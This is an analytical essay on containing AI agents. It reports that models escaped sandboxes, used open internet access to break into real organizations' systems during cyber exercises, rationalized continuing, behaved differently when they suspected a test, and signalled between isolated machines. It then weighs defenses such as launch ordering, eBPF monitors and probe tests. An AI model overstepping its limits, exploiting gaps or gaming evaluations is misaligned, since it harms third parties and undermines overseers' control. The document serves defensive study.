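Anthropic tests what its models do in a sandbox it has deliberately weakened. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newest Mythos model was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the same release, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

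Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

A drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, but 3.1% isn't negligible for a service that runs thousands of tasks a day. That rate applies only when there is a gap to use, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the total number of tasks. The scenarios put a weakness within the model's reach, and most ordinary tasks presumably don't. The test also doesn't measure speed, because a deliberately weakened sandbox stays weak for the whole scenario.

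The figures are harder to interpret because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios. It uses the gap at rate r₁ when it suspects a test and at rate r₀ when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

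m = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀.

If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, r₁ is zero and r₀ = m / (1 − s). With m at 3.1%, the rate without suspicion would be 6.2% if the model suspected half the scenarios, and 31% if it suspected nine in ten. (Both shares are invented.)

Suspicion could also push the measured rate up, because a model may think that a harmful action doesn't matter in a simulation. If the model uses the gap only when it suspects a test, r₀ is zero. So 3.1% could be too low or too high, depending on how suspicion changes the model's behavior, which is unknown.

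If Opus 5.5 was less suspicious than Mythos 5.2 and still had nearly the same rate, suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement over Mythos 5. But the comparison is weak, because suspicion doesn't always show in a model's output.

AISI's own tests suggest that the improvement isn't general. In July 2026 AISI reported some cheating in each of its cyber capability evaluations, though not necessarily in every run. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach victims through software they install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, which shows that newer models aren't necessarily more restrained. Anthropic and AISI used different tests, so their rates can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's.

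### Four incidents in security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. In September it added a fourth incident and assessed the models' conduct. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models.

All four happened in exercises from the same outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

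Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. In its assessment, Anthropic faults the models for biased reasoning, or interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and for recklessness, or pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

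In some experiments, Anthropic restarted a model from a point in its original run and changed the information it received. When the changes made it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run after identifying its target as real. It continued in most of the repeated runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

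Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but made a different mistake, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

The assumption that anything reachable is permitted also matters during these windows. An agent that starts work in a pod before the network policy takes effect may connect to an internal server. If it reasons as Opus 4.7 did, it may treat the server as part of its task, without intending to get round a limit. A late policy can therefore be dangerous even with an agent that would have respected it.

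The models used access that was already open, in exercises that told them to attack something, unlike the adversary in Wang's seccomp proposal, which sets out to defeat a check. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It thinks models are unlikely to exploit open access this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack and the normal safeguards are on.

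Anthropic then rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In a misconfigured exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this case, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

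The rate is about 30% here, compared with about 3% in the weakened sandbox. Some of the difference may be due to the models, since Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 are newer. The tasks also differ. A model that has been told to attack and has no legitimate way to succeed is under more pressure to exceed its limits than one doing ordinary work with a gap available. No single percentage can describe how willing a model is to use a gap, and tests that resemble the agent's actual job are a better guide for an operator.

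Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict these incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. It has since added one, but it expects that other situations remain untested.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Even a perfect sandbox with the same network rule would not have stopped those actions, because the rule allowed the connections.

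OpenAI's agents also got out of their test environments. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company paused training for two weeks in late July and again after an incident on 20 September. The September incident came a month after OpenAI announced security improvements, and the company attributed it to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

### What kind of gap the incidents involved

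None of these explanations involves a startup or enrollment window. AISI's incident did not require a gap of any kind. Anthropic's four incidents arose from internet access that was open throughout. OpenAI described the September failure as a gap in its controls, not as a rule that took effect late. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that the earlier OpenAI escape relied on previously unknown software flaws, which also stay open until someone fixes them.

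This is weak evidence that windows are harmless, partly because there are few cases. Excluding AISI's incident, there are six containment failures, and no one blamed any of them on a window. If the six were a random sample of independent failures, windows could account for up to 39% of all such failures (at 95% confidence). But four of them happened in exercises from one partner, so they aren't independent and the true limit is higher.

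An agent that isn't looking for windows is also much more likely to come across a standing gap than a window. If a network is open for only the first two seconds of a ten-hour run, a connection attempt at a random moment has a 1 in 18,000 chance of falling within that window, while a standing gap is open at every attempt. Accidental discoveries would therefore be almost entirely of standing gaps, even if windows were just as common.

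Windows are also harder to detect afterwards. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no further incidents of similar severity.

The wider scan is good evidence of what Anthropic's models did over long runs, but a transcript mainly records a model's reasoning, its commands and their output. If a package's installation script sends data out before a network rule takes effect, the model may receive no sign of it, and the transcript may not record it. A security monitor that starts at the same time as the workload may also miss it.

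All the incidents also come from training or testing environments at AI laboratories and a government institute. Most of the published window flaws affect other software, such as container runtimes, cluster network plugins and coding products. Researchers found many of those flaws by inspecting the software, not by tracing a break-in. The absence of a known incident is about as consistent with agents rarely using windows as with nobody being able to tell when they do.

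### Whether sandboxing can be enough

The 2026 incidents started an argument about whether better sandboxes would solve the problem. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote mainly to assess other people's arguments. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, he points out that agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions for one another through a shared service, and that the instructions changed the recipients' behavior. Personal agents share email, chat and documents in a similar way. Green concludes that they have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines.

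This argument holds even if the sandbox works correctly, because a message can pass through a channel that an agent's policy allows while each agent stays within its own limits. Closing the channel would stop the message, but users who want help with email need an assistant that can read it.

The best counterargument predates Green's essay. It comes from a July comment, also quoted by Willison, in which the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that an open model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped in the same way. Ptacek wrote, "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". On this view, the escape shows how poor one company's sandbox was but little about sandboxing in general. Martin Alderson, who had expected trouble mainly from badly configured sandboxes on users' own machines, similarly suggests that the escapes reflect the laboratories'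 approach to security.

The incidents mostly support Ptacek on this point. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and isolating a test machine from the internet is an old and well-understood task. But the laboratories had money, expertise and a strong reason to get it right, and they still failed. Anyone who argues that sound sandboxes are enough has to explain how ordinary companies will build them.

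In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because too much of the machine's software is open to attack. The tester's complaint was partly about convenience features, such as a display, that most agents don't need, so it applies less to small virtual machines that leave those features out.

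Green and Ptacek are partly answering different questions. Ptacek addresses whether a sandbox can keep an agent away from things its policy forbids, while Green's passage about worms concerns harm that an agent can do through things its policy allows. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, makes the same distinction. It says that sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and that separate limits on the agent's authority have to determine what it may do there. In one of the group's examples, an agent had permission to call a gym's booking service, but the permission didn't specify whose reservation the agent could change.

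Few people in this argument think agents should run without a sandbox. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whose advice Willison endorses, recommends running unattended agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access and no keys or cloud credentials inside. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown as agents have been given more access. Containment can limit that damage even when nobody can predict what the model will do.

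Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense", and says that a model should behave well when the other layers fail. That seems right for permitted channels, where a network rule can't distinguish a harmful email from a useful one. But when a network rule is missing or late, relying on the model's good behavior is a poor substitute for fixing the rule. The operator can test whether the rule is in force before the agent starts, whereas even the developer can't yet reliably predict how the agent will behave without the rule.

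## Designs that leave no window

An operator who can tell when a restriction is in force can also make the untrusted program wait for it. In several recent designs, the launcher applies the restrictions before it runs the untrusted code, and if it can't apply one, it doesn't run the code.

Suppose a program needs n restrictions, and restriction i comes into force at time tᵢ. The program has no startup window for any of them if

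t0 ≥ max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

The program therefore can't start until the slowest restriction is ready. If the file rules are ready after 2 milliseconds and the network rules after 900, the program waits 900 milliseconds, even if it doesn't need the network until later.

The same condition covers failures. If a restriction never takes effect, its tᵢ is infinite and the program never starts. A launcher that stops waiting after ten seconds and starts the program anyway violates the condition, even if it normally works. The repaired runc meets the condition when it refuses to start a container whose paths it can't look up safely.

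### Sandlock's launch order

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock enforces each policy at the earliest point where it can make a sound decision. The kernel enforces any rule that can be expressed before the command starts. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on information available later, such as the address a program is connecting to. If neither can decide without a race, Sandlock denies the operation.

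Between fork and exec, the child applies its Landlock rules, then its seccomp filter, and then waits for the supervisor to attach. Calls referred to an absent supervisor would stall or fail anyway, so the wait mainly keeps a command from starting and then hanging halfway through.

At startup, Sandlock also checks which version of Landlock's interface the kernel supports, and stops if it is below 6. Landlock's first version restricted file access, version 4 added limits on TCP ports, and version 6 added limits on signals and some local sockets. A sandbox that accepted version 3 would run on more machines but leave TCP connections unrestricted for the whole session. Version 6 requires Linux 6.12, which rules out many computers still in use. Sandlock would not start, for example, on the laptop Galletta used to test BPFence, which ran Ubuntu 24.04 with Linux 6.8.

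The supervisor has to know about each new process the command creates, because it may need to freeze every process that shares memory before it checks a command's arguments. Sandlock therefore briefly traces each call that creates a process and registers the child before it runs any of the user's code, which prevents an enrollment window inside the sandbox. In a test with 1,000 forks, Sandlock created about 1,900 confined processes a second, and about 30% more with the feature that needs this registration switched off. The feature therefore adds roughly 0.12 milliseconds per process.

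The same order can apply when the rules change partway through a job. Sandlock can hold an exec call while the agent's harness decides what to do, so the harness can withdraw network access before a test program runs its first instruction. But the harness has to detect when setup is over, and a command's name is poor evidence of that. It is safer to run setup and tests as separate stages, each a new process tree with its own restrictions from the start. Sandlock connects such stages with pipes but doesn't control what passes through them, so a compromised first stage can still send misleading data to the second.

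Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to each command. In Wang and Zheng's startup test, Docker with root privileges took roughly 260 milliseconds to run a program that only prints a line of text, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. For an agent that runs 60 commands in a task, Sandlock would add 0.3 seconds, while starting a new Docker container for every command would add about 16 seconds. Sandlock can also slow programs after they start. When the supervisor has to handle each network message, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

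Sandlock's threat model assumes that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's own runtime can be trusted. It excludes kernel flaws, side channels (information that leaks through effects such as timing), attackers who already have privileges on the machine, and deliberate exhaustion of resources that the whole kernel shares. Excluding kernel flaws is the most serious of these limits for a capable agent, because a single flaw can defeat Landlock and seccomp together, even if everything launches in the right order.

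### BPFence and its target list

An eBPF program on a security hook acts on every process on the machine as soon as an operator attaches it, so BPFence limits each policy to a list of target processes or cgroups. Unlike Sandlock, BPFence therefore has to do its setup in the right order. If it attached a policy before filling in the list, the policy would briefly apply to every process, and a policy that kills processes for violations could terminate unrelated programs.

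BPFence's background service therefore works in three phases. It loads the eBPF programs into the kernel, fills in the target list, and only then attaches the programs to their hooks. When an operator changes a policy, the service loads the new programs and copies the target list to them before it detaches the old ones. An unconfigured monitor is therefore never active. (For a rule that depends on a process's history, the records of that history have to carry over too, or a process that read a secret before the change will look innocent after it.)

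This order protects processes that the policy should leave alone. It doesn't ensure that the policy covers its targets from their first instruction. Let a be the time when BPFence attaches the policy and e the time when a process goes on the list. The policy covers the process from the start only if

max(a, e) ≤ t0.

The three phases guarantee that e ≤ a for the processes on the original list, but not that a ≤ t0. BPFence lets through every process that isn't on the list, so adding a process late creates an enrollment window.

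Galletta assumes that the monitor covers a process from its start. The proof that a BPFence monitor misses no violations depends on this assumption, because it requires every relevant event to reach the monitor. The hooks must therefore be in place before any such event can happen, and the proof does not cover a process that started before they were.

BPFence can recognize known patterns of misuse, but its threat model also assumes an attacker who doesn't actively try to evade a known policy, so its guarantees don't yet extend to an agent that does. The software includes two countermeasures against evasion, which Galletta calls a first step. It passes a process's history on to its child processes, so that a program can't escape a rule by splitting its work between them, and it identifies files by more than their names.

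A fairly complex BPFence policy reduced the throughput of the nginx web server by 5.5%, from about 156,000 requests a second to 147,000. Opening and closing a file took 4.6% longer even for processes outside the target list, because the kernel still has to check whether they are on it.

### Starting a process in its control group

A launcher can satisfy e ≤ t0 by putting a cgroup, instead of a process, on the policy's list. An operator can create an empty cgroup, set its limits and list it before starting anything in it, whereas a process can't be listed until it exists.

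By default, a new Linux process starts in its parent's cgroup, and the launcher moves it afterwards. Since Linux 5.7, a launcher can use the clone3 system call to create the process directly inside another cgroup, but only with cgroup version 2. If the launcher isn't allowed to use that cgroup, the call fails without creating a process, so the design fails closed without extra code.

Moving a process into a cgroup after it has started can have lasting effects. The memory it already uses still counts against the old cgroup. If a command takes 3 gigabytes before the harness moves it into a cgroup with a 1-gigabyte limit, the new limit doesn't apply to those 3 gigabytes. Any children the command created before the move also stay in the old cgroup.

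Launchers such as runc already move the child before it calls exec, so untrusted code never runs in the wrong cgroup. Creating the process directly in its target cgroup mainly saves these launchers a step that could fail. The benefit is greater for a harness that starts a command with an ordinary library function and then uses its process ID to move it, because the command is already running by then. Creating the process in the target cgroup adds almost no runtime overhead, but many standard library functions for starting programs don't support it. The policy also has to prevent the process from moving itself to another cgroup later.

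### Rules that outrank the agent's own

A rule that is in force from the start is still useless if the agent can change it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBPF system in which agents write some of their own rules. (Zheng also co-wrote *Sandlock*.) A privileged process loads the enforcement engine and the operator's policy before the agent starts. Every rule loaded by then, whether a person or another AI agent wrote it, outranks any rule the agent adds.

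ActPlane groups processes into domains, arranged as a tree. If P(D) is the set of rules that apply in domain D, then

P(D) = P(parent of D) ∪ (rules added in D).

An agent can add rules for itself and for any agents it starts, but it can't remove or weaken the rules it inherits. A check inside the kernel rejects additions that would remove or weaken inherited rules indirectly. For example, if the operator forbids an action unless a condition is met, the agent can't add a rule that makes the condition appear met.

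Agents write rules because the operator often doesn't know enough in advance to write them. Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 instructions about things an operating system could in principle observe. Only 26% of these were specific enough to enforce as written. "Run the full test suite before committing", for instance, doesn't name the command that runs the tests. Somebody has to look at the project, or sometimes at the current task, to turn such an instruction into a rule.

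A separate agent can read the project and write these rules before the main agent starts, which gives them the higher rank. But then anyone who can influence that agent, for instance by planting text in the project, can influence rules that the main agent must obey. ActPlane still protects the operator's own rules as long as a trusted process loads them, so the most important limits should probably not depend on a model that has read untrusted files.

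Before each of 361 personal-assistant tasks in a test, ActPlane loaded safety rules written by an agent. The rules prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without them. They were in force from the start, so a startup window can't explain the remaining 26%. Most likely, the rules didn't cover those actions.

A second test used 190 recorded sessions of coding agents. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three methods that check individual tool calls. It also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions where the agent obeyed the rules, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

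ActPlane's three possible responses also differ in timing. A "block" rule refuses an operation before it happens. A "kill" rule ends the process only after the operation, so the forbidden action can happen once. A "notify" rule only sends the agent a message. An operator needs "block" to keep a secret from leaving the machine.

With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. A rule about a particular command doesn't stop a different program that does the same job, although ActPlane can still detect that program's connections and file writes. It doesn't examine file contents, and it can't withstand an attacker who takes over the kernel.

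### Denying traffic or holding the workload

When rules come from another machine, a launcher can start the program with no network access, as Amazon's strict mode does, or hold the program until the rules arrive.

Denying traffic first is fairly simple on a single computer. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a practical guide from November 2026, recommends putting an agent's tools on a network with no way out and connecting them to the model through a local socket. Its alternative is a firewall rule combined with a proxy that forwards only approved requests. The first arrangement has no blocking rule that could arrive late. If the operator later adds a route through a proxy, a delay in adding it only keeps the agent offline longer.

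This approach causes startup failures that make operators avoid strict mode, and it covers only the network. While the program waits, it can read any file or credential it has access to, then send the contents out as soon as the policy permits a suitable connection.

A monitor that only records events can't work this way, because it doesn't deny anything. The launcher has to hold the workload until the monitor confirms that it covers that workload, as Tetragon's optional runtime hook is meant to ensure. A message that the monitor is running isn't enough, because its hooks may have failed to attach.

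Kubernetes' readiness probes, readiness gates and scheduling gates don't ensure that the monitor is ready before a pod's containers start. Readiness probes and readiness gates decide when a pod may receive traffic from other services, but its containers are already running by then. Scheduling gates do hold a pod back, but they act before Kubernetes has chosen a node, so they can't confirm that the monitor on that node is ready. The wait has to happen on the node, before the container runtime starts the program.

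Holding workloads makes them depend on everything they wait for. If a start needs k independent components, and component i is available with probability aᵢ, the start succeeds with probability

a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ.

If a task needs three components to start and each is available 99.9% of the time, about 99.7% of starts succeed. A platform with 5,000 starts a day would see about 15 failures. If the launcher instead stopped waiting and started the program anyway, those 15 tasks would run with at least one protection missing, and probably nobody would notice. In practice the failures won't be independent, because a faulty update to the monitor could stop every new task at once. That is a good reason to try updates on a few machines first.

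A gate also checks the monitor only when the workload starts. If the monitor crashes later, the operator needs a way to pause the workload, or an option like Tetragon's that keeps the rules in the kernel.

### Limits outside a virtual machine

Before a virtual machine boots, the host creates its virtual disks and network card and sets its memory limit. The host can also install a firewall rule for the network card at this stage. Because the machine can't run any code until it boots, these limits are in force before any program inside it starts.

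OpenAI has built its training environment in layers of this kind. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, points out that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the layout. Code runs in a restricted container inside a light virtual machine. Firewalls and network rules around the physical server limit its connections, and a separate permission system controls which cloud services the server can use. The outer layers should hold even if a model gains control of the whole server.

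凤凰网 doesn't say in what order OpenAI sets up these layers for each new virtual machine, but a firewall around a server can be in place long before a virtual machine starts there. If the firewall's rules apply to all traffic from the server, a new machine needs no enrollment and has no startup window for the connections those rules block. If the firewall covers only machines on a list, a new machine has an enrollment window until it is added.

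The models also need an internet connection much less, because OpenAI saved and indexed a large collection of web pages on which they now practice searching and browsing. According to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026), the company intends to keep live internet out of this training until better safeguards exist. Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

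In August, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had strengthened its network boundaries so that one compromised workload could not by itself reach the internet or internal networks. In the September incident, a model still got online through a misconfigured name server. A layered design therefore depends on the configuration of each permitted service, which can be wrong from the first day.

The new environment also has some outside links, which OpenAI needs to collect measurements, store logs and manage authentication. To test the outer boundary on its own, OpenAI assumed that AI agents had already escaped the sandbox and avoided the monitoring, and gave them full control of a host in a purpose-built copy of the system. In one test, according to 凤凰网, an agent still reached outside addresses through a standing gap, a connection that the firewall permitted. OpenAI says it has repaired the problems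 it found.

Other agents escaped from the virtual machines by combining several software flaws, and some exchanged signals between separate machines that shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and several open-source projects, and added monitoring for the signals. Constantin reports that the agents found no easy escape that the monitors would miss, but that OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

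Such an environment is expensive. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) on these tests alone, and somebody has to maintain the saved copy of the web. An ordinary company can apply the same principle more cheaply with a small virtual machine and a firewall rule on the host.

In the simple version, the host can detect a connection from the virtual machine but usually can't identify which program inside made it. The outer rule therefore has to permit everything that any program in the machine needs, including package downloads during setup. To avoid leaving those downloads permitted afterward, the operator can run setup in a separate machine, or pause the machine after setup and tighten the rule before resuming it. An operator who pauses the machine also has to cut the connections that setup opened, because some firewalls don't apply new rules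 to existing connections.

### Testing with the first program

Any of these designs can fail because of a mistake in its configuration. The InsiderLLM guide describes tests of several ways to cut off an agent's network, two of which failed silently. Settings in the service manager systemd, applied for an ordinary user, were supposed to block the network but let all traffic through. A firewall rule meant for the agent alone also rejected the last packets of other users' connections.

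An operator can look for such mistakes with a probe, a small harmless program that attempts operations the policy should refuse. The checks that Wang and Zheng ran on Sandlock are a good model for one. Eight of the ten checks formed pairs, in which one operation should fail and a similar one should succeed, and the other two tested resource limits. The pairs matter because a connection can also fail when the server is down. If the permitted connection fails too, the operator can't conclude that the policy blocked the forbidden one.

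To test for a startup window as well, the probe has to take the place of the workload's first program:

1. The operator prepares harmless targets, such as an empty file in a forbidden directory and a test server that stores nothing, and confirms that an unconfined program can reach them.
2. The usual launcher starts the probe with the same image, settings and policy as the real workload.
3. The probe attempts the forbidden and permitted operations immediately, and repeats them for several seconds.
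4. It records the time and result of each attempt.

The test passes only if every forbidden operation fails from the first attempt. If early attempts succeed and later ones fail, the time of the first refusal is roughly the length of the window. The probe should be a small compiled program, because an interpreter such as Python's can take tens of milliseconds to start, and a short window could close before the first attempt.

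The probe also has to run under the same restrictions as the workload. AppArmor, for example, often chooses a profile by the program's path, so a probe stored elsewhere may run under a different profile. For an agent product, the operator needs to start the probe in every way the product starts programs, including through setup steps and MCP servers.

One clean result says little about a window that appears only sometimes. If n independent starts all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as

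1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. For 300 starts this is about 1%, which on a platform with 5,000 starts a day would allow 50 unprotected tasks. Bringing the limit down to one a day takes about 15,000 clean starts. The starts should also include bad conditions, such as a busy machine, a newly added node and a monitor that has just restarted, because 15,000 starts on a quiet machine say little about those.

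An operator can instead run the probe at every start and launch the workload only if the probe passes. This also catches configuration mistakes introduced after the original test, but it adds a short delay and a little more trusted code.

The operator should test the failure case separately, by withholding the policy or stopping the monitor in a test environment and confirming that the workload does not start. If the workload starts anyway, the system has a window whenever the policy is missing or the monitor is down, even if it passes every other check.

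A probe can find only the gaps it tries. It is also unlikely to reveal a check-use race, which requires something to change at exactly the right moment between the check and the use. Developers can learn more about these races by forcing the change in a test copy, as Naeem and Henry did with the Cyrus mail server.
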